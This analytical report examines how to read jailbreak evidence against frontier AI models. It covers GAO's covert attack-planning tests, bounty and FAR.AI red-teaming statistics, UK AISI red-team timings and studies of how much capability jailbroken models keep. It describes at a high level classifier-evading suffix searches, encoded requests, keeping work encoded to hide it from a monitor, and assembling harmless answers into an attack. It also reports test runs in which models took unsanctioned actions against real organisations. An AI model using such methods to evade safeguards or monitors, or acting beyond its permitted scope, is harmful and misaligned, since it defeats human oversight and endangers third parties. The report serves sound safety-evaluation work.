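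The result also depended on who the attackers were. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions when the two classifiers were used in sequence. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty programme alone, it would have concluded that the system had withstood the attacks.

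One more grading choice in the paper favours the defender. To compare classifiers quickly, Cunningham and colleagues ran them on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point while the model was writing. A user might already have read much of the answer by then, and they acknowledge that this may make the attack success rate look lower than it is.

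### The GAO tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) made these choices very differently in its covert tests. It used two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators randomly assigned each of the four platforms to one scenario and tested each one once. GAO has not disclosed which platform produced which plan.

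Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that GAO counted a plan as viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". One of the experts it consulted was a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. The investigators did not test every step and found some errors, such as a map with roads in the wrong places.

An experienced bomb technician is better than a language model at judging whether instructions would work, because a grader that rewards detail and confidence can miss practical errors. But "likely" still leaves a lot to judgement when nobody has tried every step. An error on a map may be trivial, but an error in an untested step could make the whole plan fail.

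Counted by platform, GAO's success rate was 100%, since it got a plan from each of the four. The rate per prompt must have been lower, because each platform's safeguards intervened at some point, but GAO's public summary doesn't give the number of prompts. A single run also can't show how often each platform's safeguards would fail. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, acknowledged that the tests were not a statistically significant sample. The results can't be used to rank the platforms either, because GAO didn't test them all on the same scenario.

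GAO judged that the same work would take weeks or months without a chatbot. This estimate may well be right, but the public summary does not explain how GAO reached it and describes no comparison with a search engine.

News organisations described the results differently. The summary of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) says the guardrails "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing plans. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says investigators could bypass the safeguards. Walsh told reporters that "those safeguards didn't work" because the investigators had got the information they wanted.

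Walsh is right if a safeguard is meant to keep dangerous information from a determined user, but developers usually claim less. Anthropic replied that it doesn't dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system, and the companies told GAO that they use several layers of protection. In their view, a safeguard can be worth having if it stops careless attackers and slows down the rest. GAO's test was not designed to measure either effect, because its investigators knew common bypass techniques and kept going until they had a plan.

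*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes the investigators as "posing as ordinary users", while Lichtenberg describes them as posing as would-be attackers. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the investigators hid who they were and then behaved like attackers. But a reader who sees only "ordinary users" may conclude that anyone could do the same in an afternoon, whereas GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

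OpenAI and Google also objected that GAO had tested older models. The objection is fair as far as the products on sale in November are concerned, but it doesn't make the spring result wrong. The companies say they have improved their safeguards since then, but measuring any improvement would require a new test.

It is also unclear how much the safeguards slowed the investigators down. The "less than 12 hours" includes both the planning and any delay the safeguards caused. To separate the two, GAO would have had to repeat the assignments on versions of the same models without safeguards, which only the companies could have supplied.

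## From the cases found to the cases not found

Red-teamers are looking for failures, so they drop ideas that lead nowhere, go back to the ones that nearly worked, and write up the attempt that succeeded. Bounty programmes reinforce this because they mostly pay for successes. This kind of search can prove that a failure exists, but it is poor evidence of how common such failures are, because the reported cases are not a random sample of users' requests, or even of the attackers' own attempts.

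Suppose thirty pupils spend an evening trying to get full solutions out of the algebra assistant, and by morning there are three screenshots of full solutions in the class chat. The screenshots prove that the assistant can be made to give full solutions, but they don't show whether the pupils needed ten attempts or ten thousand.

### At least one success in many tries

If every try has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the tries are independent, the chance that all of *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which grows quickly with the number of tries:

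| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that resists 9,999 of every 10,000 jailbreak attempts will still probably fail at least once in 10,000 attempts, and people often make that many. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task, or one per 50,000 attempts. At that rate, another 100,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one more. Someone who saw only the two successful transcripts could not work this out without knowing how many attempts were made.

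Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work than the formula assumes. They also repeat small variations on the same bad idea, and when they do, a thousand attempts may amount to only a few dozen independent ones. The formula is still a useful check on intuition, since most people underestimate how likely someone is to find a rare failure when many people look for it.

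### What a test without successes rules out

If testers make *n* tries and none succeeds, the success rate may be zero, or it may be small and they were unlucky. The usual approach is to find the highest success rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would still have a 5% chance, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%.

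This is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because at a rate of 0.3%, another 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A test without successes therefore can't rule out that a second test of the same size would very likely produce one.

The bound also covers only attempts drawn from the same pool as those in the test. If the testers were amateurs typing by hand, it places no limit on what an expert with automated tools could do.

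### FAR.AI's random search

FAR.AI avoided part of the selection problem by drawing attacks at random and counting the failures along with the successes. It collected known techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 from the same techniques.

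Timm and colleagues tried these 1,500 attacks on each model in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they began with eight requests per field and dropped any attack that succeeded on fewer than four. The remaining attacks had to succeed on at least half of a second set of 24 requests before being tried on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one or more fields.

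| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 (estimated) |

The 1,000 attacks were a random sample, so the first column can be read as a rate, which is rare in this field. About 6% of random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 and about 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

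The second column shows how much the pool matters. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate rose from under 2% to 46% when an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations. If FAR.AI had run only 100 random attacks on Gemini, it would have had a 16% chance of seeing no successes. The rule of three would then have put the success rate below 3%. That is correct for random attacks, but nearly half of the red-teamer's attacks would have worked.

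The same caution applies when a test finds no successes. For Fable 5, no success in 1,000 random attacks means that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations are universal, but up to about 300,000 could still be. No success in the 500 expert-guided attacks puts the limit at 0.6%, but only for the kinds of attacks that one red-teamer chose. FAR.AI's automated graders also missed nearly a quarter of the successes that human reviewers confirmed, so an attack that worked on three-quarters of the requests would probably have scored too low to count.

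The dollar figures also depend on how they are calculated. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, but has to make sure it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests, adjusting for attacks that are nearly identical. By this method, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as the cheapest field for jailbreaking Grok, at $24, apparently from the simpler calculation.

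The $14,200 comes from the rule of three. Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it calculated what the search would have cost on average if about three of the attacks had been universal. A lucky attacker could pay less, and one without FAR.AI's software might pay much more. The estimate also depends heavily on the size of the test, since a longer search without success would have produced a higher figure. The estimate for Grok 4.5 is also $14,200 in biology, where none of the attacks was universal.

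### The attacks FAR.AI left out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is not the hardest possible one.

The exclusion hardly affects the verdict on Grok 4.5, which fixed attacks had already broken. It matters much more for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. So FAR.AI's zeros are good evidence that an attacker who recombines public techniques will struggle against these two models, but not that a patient attacker who adapts will.

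Some evidence suggests that the difference is real. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). UK AISI still found some, according to Callahan (2026), in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, and they enabled the model to develop exploits autonomously. FAR.AI found none on the same model in July. The safeguards may have improved in between, since OpenAI says it fixes reported jailbreaks and tests again. But UK AISI may also have succeeded because it used methods that FAR.AI did not use.

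FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 also has little bearing on whether Amazon's researchers found a bypass in June. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier. It also chose requests that have little or no legitimate use, whereas Amazon's researchers asked for code repairs. FAR.AI would therefore not have counted a technique that works only on repair requests.

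### Hours needed by an expert team

UK AISI reports how long its red team needs to break a model, a measure that does account for adaptive attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours for the second. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference at 40-fold, but only for certain categories of malicious request.

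That restriction is important because the gap mentioned earlier, between five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms, was within a single model. Davies also found a range from about 30 minutes to five hours across different companies' latest models. He attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, rather than to models becoming more capable. A single time given for a whole model can therefore be thirty times too long for a field that the developer did not prioritise.

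The team has broken every model it has tried, so the only result left to compare is how long each one took. Davies calls this a rough measure. One reason is luck. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour and needs six hours on average, it will succeed within the first hour about 15% of the time and need more than ten hours about 19% of the time. A difference between five and six hours therefore means almost nothing, but one between ten minutes and seven hours is hard to attribute to chance. Another reason is that attackers also improve. CNAS reports that UK AISI developed a stronger automated method in February 2026, so times from 2025 and 2026 don't reflect the same attacking ability.

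A report of how long a jailbreak took should also describe what the jailbreak could do. UK AISI jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the technique worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts by itself. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), probably referring to the same test, reported that the red team had coaxed the newest ChatGPT into giving "hacking tips", which a reader would take for a narrow jailbreak.

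### Testing Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic's system card describes several attempts to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the launch on 9 June. These are the main ones:

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts | two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | none |
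| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days to adapt an earlier attack | one browser exploit; some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short, mostly simple tasks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single questions; some steps of longer tasks |

By the rule of three, the private bounty's results imply a success rate below 0.15% per submission. But the participants could not automate their attacks or go back a step after a block. UK AISI used both automated and manual methods and found a working jailbreak for the same model within hours. Bounty hunters had to complete a task, while UK AISI at first only wanted answers to questions. Even so, nobody could have predicted UK AISI's result from the bounty's.

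Most of the work in the bounty, the largest test in the table, was on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, with the same classifier and a slightly different detector, according to the card. Anthropic cited the bounty's "over 1,000 hours" in its launch post as evidence for the new classifiers, and it lists the use of a different setup among the test's limits.

Two accounts of this testing in June gave readers different impressions. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Two weeks later, CNAS, citing the card, wrote that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. CNAS mentioned this directly after the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so a reader could easily conclude that Fable 5 had also been universally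 jailbroken.

According to UK AISI's summary in the card, the extended jailbreak "sometimes" enabled several malicious steps in a row, but the team could not reliably get the model through a complete long task. CNAS left out both qualifications. CNAS also listed the times for the two models side by side, although UK AISI had warned against comparing its time on Fable 5 with its tests of other models because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

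Anthropic's sentence is accurate by Anthropic's own definition, but it is less careful than the launch post from three days earlier. That post said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far" and that UK AISI had "made progress towards one". The statement of 12 June leaves out both the restriction and the progress. Both matter because UK AISI's first jailbreak worked on questions from more than one area of cyberattack. FAR.AI, which tests models on questions rather than long agentic tasks, would call such a technique universal if it worked on 75% of the questions. The card doesn't give the percentage, so we can't tell whether Fable 5 had already failed by FAR.AI's standard.

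UK AISI was still testing Fable 5 when it came out. Anthropic reported that, as of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. For the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is a different claim, based on work by a different group of testers. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test the new model before its release. A developer can get a cleaner result by improving its safeguards or by losing its best attackers, and a report that nothing was found doesn't show which happened.

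### What a finding should do to one's beliefs

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a jailbreak should change someone's opinion of a model's safeguards. What counts is how much more likely the finding is if the safeguards are bad than if they are good. In symbols, with *E* for the finding:

P(bad | *E*) = P(*E* | bad) × P(bad) / [P(*E* | bad) × P(bad) + P(*E* | good) × P(good)]

Imagine 100 models, 20 badly guarded and 80 well guarded (all numbers here are invented). A single try at a narrow jailbreak succeeds one time in 20 on a badly guarded model and one time in 1,000 on a well-guarded one. A team makes 3,000 tries on each model. By the formula for repeated tries, it will find a narrow jailbreak in practically all of the badly guarded models and in 95% of the well-guarded ones. Suppose also that it finds a universal jailbreak in 80% of the badly guarded models and 5% of the well-guarded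 ones.

| Result of the campaign | Badly guarded models | Well-guarded models | Chance that such a model is badly guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak found | 20 | 76 | 21% |
| Universal jailbreak found | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| No universal jailbreak found | 4 | 76 | 5% |

Before the campaign, any given model had a 20% chance of being badly guarded. Finding a narrow jailbreak raises that chance only to 21%, because the team finds one in nearly every model. Finding a universal jailbreak raises it to 80%, and failing to find one lowers it to 5%.

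The 80% depends on a strict definition of "universal". If testers also use the word for techniques that get answers to many single questions but can't get a model to complete a long task, they might find one for perhaps 40% of the well-guarded models. The chance that a model with a "universal" jailbreak is badly guarded would then fall to 33%.

### Speed as evidence

An official could accept all this arithmetic and still object that it ignores how quickly the jailbreak was found. The government learned of a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 on a Thursday, two days after the model came out.

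The objection is right in principle, and the example supports it. Suppose the team finds a narrow jailbreak within its first ten tries. That happens with 40% of the badly guarded models but only 1% of the well-guarded ones, which comes to eight badly guarded models and 0.8 well-guarded ones. The chance that the model is badly guarded is then 91%, higher than if the team had needed the whole campaign to find a universal jailbreak.

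Judging a reported jailbreak requires counting everyone's tries, not just those of the person who reported it. If 1,000 people each make ten tries on a well-guarded model in its first week, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Anyone who does can truthfully report a jailbreak within ten tries, while those who fail will probably not report anything. Early claims on social media are therefore weak evidence that a model's safeguards are poor. The hacker whose claim SecurityWeek covered shortly after the launch was one of an unknown number of people attacking Fable 5 that week. Speed is much better evidence when the team was chosen in advance and would also have reported a failure, as with UK AISI. It needed a few hours on Fable 5, which counts against the safeguards, but only slightly, because this team has broken every model it has tested.

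The significance of a quick bypass also depends on what the attacker reached. Fable 5's large safety margin gave testers many chances to get a harmless answer that counts as a bypass, so a quick success of this kind is likely even on a well-guarded model. Quick access to something clearly dangerous would be far more worrying.

A narrow jailbreak may also lead to a broader one. UK AISI started with answers to single questions and spent about two more days turning them into steps of longer tasks. If a capable team tries to extend a narrow technique and fails, that is evidence that it really is narrow. A report written on the day of the discovery doesn't show whether the technique can be extended.

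The two days between launch and Amazon's warning are weaker evidence than they seem. At least five other companies called officials that week, so Amazon was probably not the only one testing the model. According to Anthropic, the technique also reached only the safety margin. The number of tries Amazon's researchers needed would be more informative than the date.

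## Whether a bypassed model keeps its abilities

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce a poor answer. How useful the answer is to an attacker depends on what the model can do at its best and how much of that ability remains under the jailbreak. If the answer is poor, a transcript of the bypass doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or the jailbreak impaired it.

### Testing without safeguards

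Testers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do at its best. FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. If attackers find an unforeseen bypass, retrain the model or steal it, results obtained with the safeguards in place no longer describe the model they have.

Few outsiders can run such tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute can because developers trust it to switch off their cyber classifiers. OpenAI confirms that the institute did this with GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's underlying capability. Switching off the classifiers doesn't undo refusal training, so a model may still decline some tasks, which would make its score too low.

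These tests carry their own risk. In July 2026, UK AISI had seven models attack simulated networks, with classifiers off and internet access on. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It stresses that the public cannot access the models in this configuration.

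### The jailbreak tax

Researchers without this kind of access have to measure the effect of a jailbreak in some other way. They also need answers they can check, and few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making harmless questions forbidden. They took maths problems and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, all with known answers, and instructed or trained models to refuse them. Then they tried eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the same model before the ban:

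jailbreak tax = (accuracy before the ban − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before the ban

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answers, so refusals don't increase the tax. Suppose the school's algebra assistant solves 90 of 100 exercises without restrictions. Under a jailbreak, it refuses 20, attempts 80 and gets 36 right. Its accuracy on the exercises it attempts is 45%, half of the original 90%, so the tax is 50%. The pupil loses 60%, because she gets 36 correct solutions instead of 90.

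In the experiments, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92% and had little to do with how often a jailbreak worked. Some jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes, so a tester who reports only the success rate leaves out much of what an attacker would want to know.

To test a model's own safeguards, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded maths problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of these. Some jailbreaks got it to answer over 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%. In one example, a jailbroken model showed detailed working but answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

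When Nikolić and colleagues reversed the ban by retraining the model, most of the accuracy came back, so the ban itself had not caused the losses. The model still had the knowledge, but some jailbreaks made that knowledge harder to use.

This was good news for developers, because attackers who bypassed the safeguards might be left with a much weaker model. It also seemed that this protection might last as models improved, since Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found no sign that the more capable versions lost less ability when jailbroken.

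### Stronger models lose less

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Bounty hunters and expert red-teamers had developed most of the jailbreaks against real safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the request in some kind of code.

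The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. They were harmless, so the models would also answer them without a jailbreak, which gave a baseline score. Zhu and colleagues phrased the questions in ten ways and kept the best score, both with and without each jailbreak, because a determined attacker would also try several phrasings.

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason as much as it could before answering, lost 7.7%. In percentage points, the average losses were 20.4 and 7.1. Opus's loss was 77% smaller than Haiku's in relative terms but 65% smaller in percentage points, because Opus started from higher scores.

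The averages hide large differences between the benchmarks (all figures are percentages of correct answers, with the jailbroken scores averaged over the 28 jailbreaks):

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Knowledge relevant to bioweapons | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
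| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Gene cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Gene cloning accounts for two-thirds of what Opus 4.6 still lost. On the other four benchmarks it lost less than three points on average.

The cloning result also shows why the tax is a poor measure of danger, since an attacker cares about the accuracy that remains, and that can rise along with the tax. Opus lost 23.8 points on cloning, more than Haiku's 17.9, but it still answered far more questions correctly when jailbroken than Haiku did without a jailbreak. Without the extra reasoning, Opus scored 75.8% on the plain questions and 62.7% when jailbroken. Extra reasoning nearly doubled the loss but still made the jailbroken model ten points more accurate.

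Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding of the disguised request. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that a model's accuracy closely followed its success at decoding the question. Opus 4.5 could read some codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that left the wording readable reduced performance by less than 10% in every model more capable than Haiku.

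This may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from greater capability. The most damaging jailbreaks in their study used another language model to rewrite the prompt, with instructions not to change the question itself. If a rewrite still loses or obscures a detail, a more capable model can't always recover it. The jailbreaks in the Anthropic study encoded the question or wrapped other text around it, so a model that could decode the question or pick it out of the text had all the details. Running both sets of jailbreaks on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of jailbreaks.

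The newer study has several limits. All the models came from one company, and Zhu and colleagues assume that jailbroken models would lose about as much performance on dangerous questions as they did on harmless ones. Most of their jailbreaks also no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers.

The multiple-choice format is another weakness. A model that hasn't understood a question with four options will still guess right a quarter of the time. Counting only the accuracy above that level raises Haiku's loss on the bioweapons benchmark from a third to almost half, but makes little difference for Opus. In half of the phrasings, the answer options came in plain text after the disguised question, which could have given the model hints. Real requests for weapon instructions don't include answer options, so the losses on open-ended requests could be larger.

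On the other hand, the result is awkward for Anthropic, which depends on people trusting its safeguards, so it is more credible than a reassuring result from the company would have been.

### Reasoning and long tasks

Jailbreaks lowered scores more when a task required reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning each benchmark needs, Zhu and colleagues compared a model's score when it answered immediately with its best score when it could reason first. The difference was about 25 points for graduate-level science and only one for the bioweapons questions. Averaged over all models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on the science questions and 12.0% on the bioweapons questions. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, since five benchmarks are too few to establish it.

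Jailbreaks may reduce performance even more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks, using software tools and delegating work to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%.

Small losses in accuracy can add up over many steps. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 99% of the time has a 72% chance of getting all of them right. At 97% per step, the chance falls to 38%. A two-point loss, which would hardly show on a question-and-answer benchmark, would cut the success rate almost in half. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect will usually be smaller.

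Part of the loss came from an attempt to stay hidden. At first, the model decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor would have noticed. Zhu and colleagues therefore had it keep its work encoded, but it managed this in only about 28% to 77% of its turns. We can't infer from the 40% figure how much a skilled attacker would lose, because the loss might be smaller with a better way to hide or larger if every step had to be hidden.

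### An attack that costs almost nothing

An average over 28 jailbreaks is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do by choosing the best one. The most effective in the study was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from Xander Davies of UK AISI and colleagues. It searches for text to add to a request until classifiers stop blocking it. Zhu and colleagues ran the attack against Anthropic's classifiers and tried the result on 25 dangerous biology requests. Between 92% and 100% of the requests got past the classifiers, depending on the model. On the harmless benchmarks, the three models that these classifiers protect lost less than 5% of their accuracy under the same attack, and Opus 4.6 with full reasoning lost 2%.

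Among the 135 added texts the search produced, those that were better at fooling the classifier did not reduce the accuracy of the answers any more than the others did.

The attack lowered the model's performance much more in the long biology tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a part of the prompt that distracted the model from its instructions, which an attacker could probably fix. They measured evasion on dangerous questions and accuracy on harmless ones. Together, the results make it likely that the answers to the dangerous questions were good, but the study did not grade them.

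Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. This follows from their results even if the tax on long tasks turns out to be large, because the tax varies widely between jailbreaks and an attacker will look for one with a low tax.

A jailbreak with a low tax can still be narrow, because the tax measures only the quality of the answers the model gives, not which requests it answers. The pupil who gets a perfect solution to exercise 12 may get nothing for exercise 13. Amazon's researchers wrote their repair request to Fable 5 in ordinary language, so the model had nothing to decode and there was probably almost no tax. Officials had good reason to assume that the model worked on those repairs with its full abilities, but they couldn't infer from this whether it would also have built an attack.

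### What the Mythos models can do

UK AISI had already measured this model family's hacking ability at full strength. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

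UK AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. It also finished an attack on a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which is a clearer sign of progress because no model had done so before. Epoch AI, a research group, combined results from several cyber tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

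The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody defended them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. UK AISI concluded from the April tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, scored modestly above Mythos Preview and far above Opus 4.8 when tested without safeguards on skills such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its classifiers passed those tasks to Opus 4.8.

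Testers could measure how much capability a jailbreak releases by running the same exercises on Fable 5 with the jailbreak. The score would show how much of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 the jailbreak released, from almost none if it was close to Opus 4.8's score to nearly all if it was close to Mythos 5's.

### The bear and the cage

Some people think such a measurement misses the point. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains their argument with an analogy, though he rejects the argument in this case. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the important fact is that it got out. Likewise, they argue, it doesn't matter that Amazon's researchers got only simple results from Fable 5, because they bypassed the safeguards on a dangerous model and the next person might ask for something worse.

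The argument has some force because Anthropic meant such requests to go to Opus 4.8, but here the stronger model did the work itself. This is more worrying because the Anthropic study suggests that a strong model may lose little of its ability when someone bypasses its safeguards.

Fable 5's classifiers check every new request, including one for a working attack, so a model whose safeguards have been bypassed once is not like a bear that can go anywhere once it leaves its cage.

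Anthropic gave the other reply, that the technique got the model to do only routine defensive work. Mowshowitz agrees. He would normally take a failure seriously even if it caused no harm, but he thinks nothing failed here, because the model is meant to repair code.

The evidence from June can't settle whether a bypassed model keeps its abilities. Weaker models could find all the flaws in Amazon's report, so the test was too easy to show whether Fable 5 could find harder ones. Anthropic's comparison with other models has the same weakness because it used the same flaws. It shows that the reported results were unexceptional, but it doesn't rule out the technique producing better ones.

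### An experiment that could decide

Mowshowitz proposed a harder test. It would use valuable, real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is, or what kind it is, would try to exploit the software with Fable 5 and Amazon's technique. Other people would try the same with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz expected the test to show no uplift, but he described it as a way to prove him wrong.

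| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Only the attempt with Fable 5 succeeds | The technique releases an ability that sets Mythos apart |
| Fable 5 helps find the flaw but not exploit it | The technique gives part of that ability, and the attacker needs skill to do the rest |
| All the attempts fail | There is no sign that the technique gives more than other models do |
| The other models succeed too | The flaw was too easy, and the test decides nothing |

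If only Fable 5 succeeded, the officials would have been right to see the bypass as more than harmless. They would still need more evidence to say that the technique unlocks a whole class of attacks, because a single flaw tests only one task. If Fable 5 failed, someone might still extend the technique later, since the experiment tests only the bypass that Amazon's researchers found.

The proposal should also have another group attack the same software with Mythos 5. If that group fails too, the task may have been too hard for the people involved or the time too short, and Fable 5's failure would mean little.

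The testers should also run the other models several times. The testers would be choosing flaws that these models had missed before, but a model that missed a flaw once may find it on the next try. A single run could therefore make Fable 5's advantage look larger than it is.

One flaw is also too few to estimate Fable 5's success rate. Even if the model had been tested on ten flaws and failed on all of them, its true success rate could be as high as 26% (the 95% upper bound, by the reasoning behind the rule of three).

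Anthropic would also have to cooperate, because its new classifier blocks the technique and the experiment requires the classifiers as they were in June. The flaws are real, so the testers should work on isolated copies of the software and tell its maintainers what they find.

### When harmless answers add up

The experiment has to count completed attacks rather than single answers, because answers that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Even if the algebra assistant gives only hints, a pupil can get the whole solution by asking for a hint on each of the ten steps.

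Mowshowitz describes how an attacker could ask Fable 5 to repair someone else's software, then compare the repaired version with the original to find the flaw. Mowshowitz doubts that this helps much. The attacker still has to work out what the change means and build the attack, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can also repair the code from Amazon's test.

His point holds for the flaws in that test, but it doesn't extend to a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find, because the repair itself then reveals something the attacker could not have got from another model. The rest of the work may be within reach of a skilled person or a weaker model with fewer safeguards, so an attacker could use the strong model only for the part that looks harmless.

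A collection of harmless answers is a concern when at least one piece is hard to get elsewhere, or when the strong model also helps the attacker work out which pieces to ask for. If a freely available model can supply each piece and the attacker knows how to put them together, the strong model adds at most speed.

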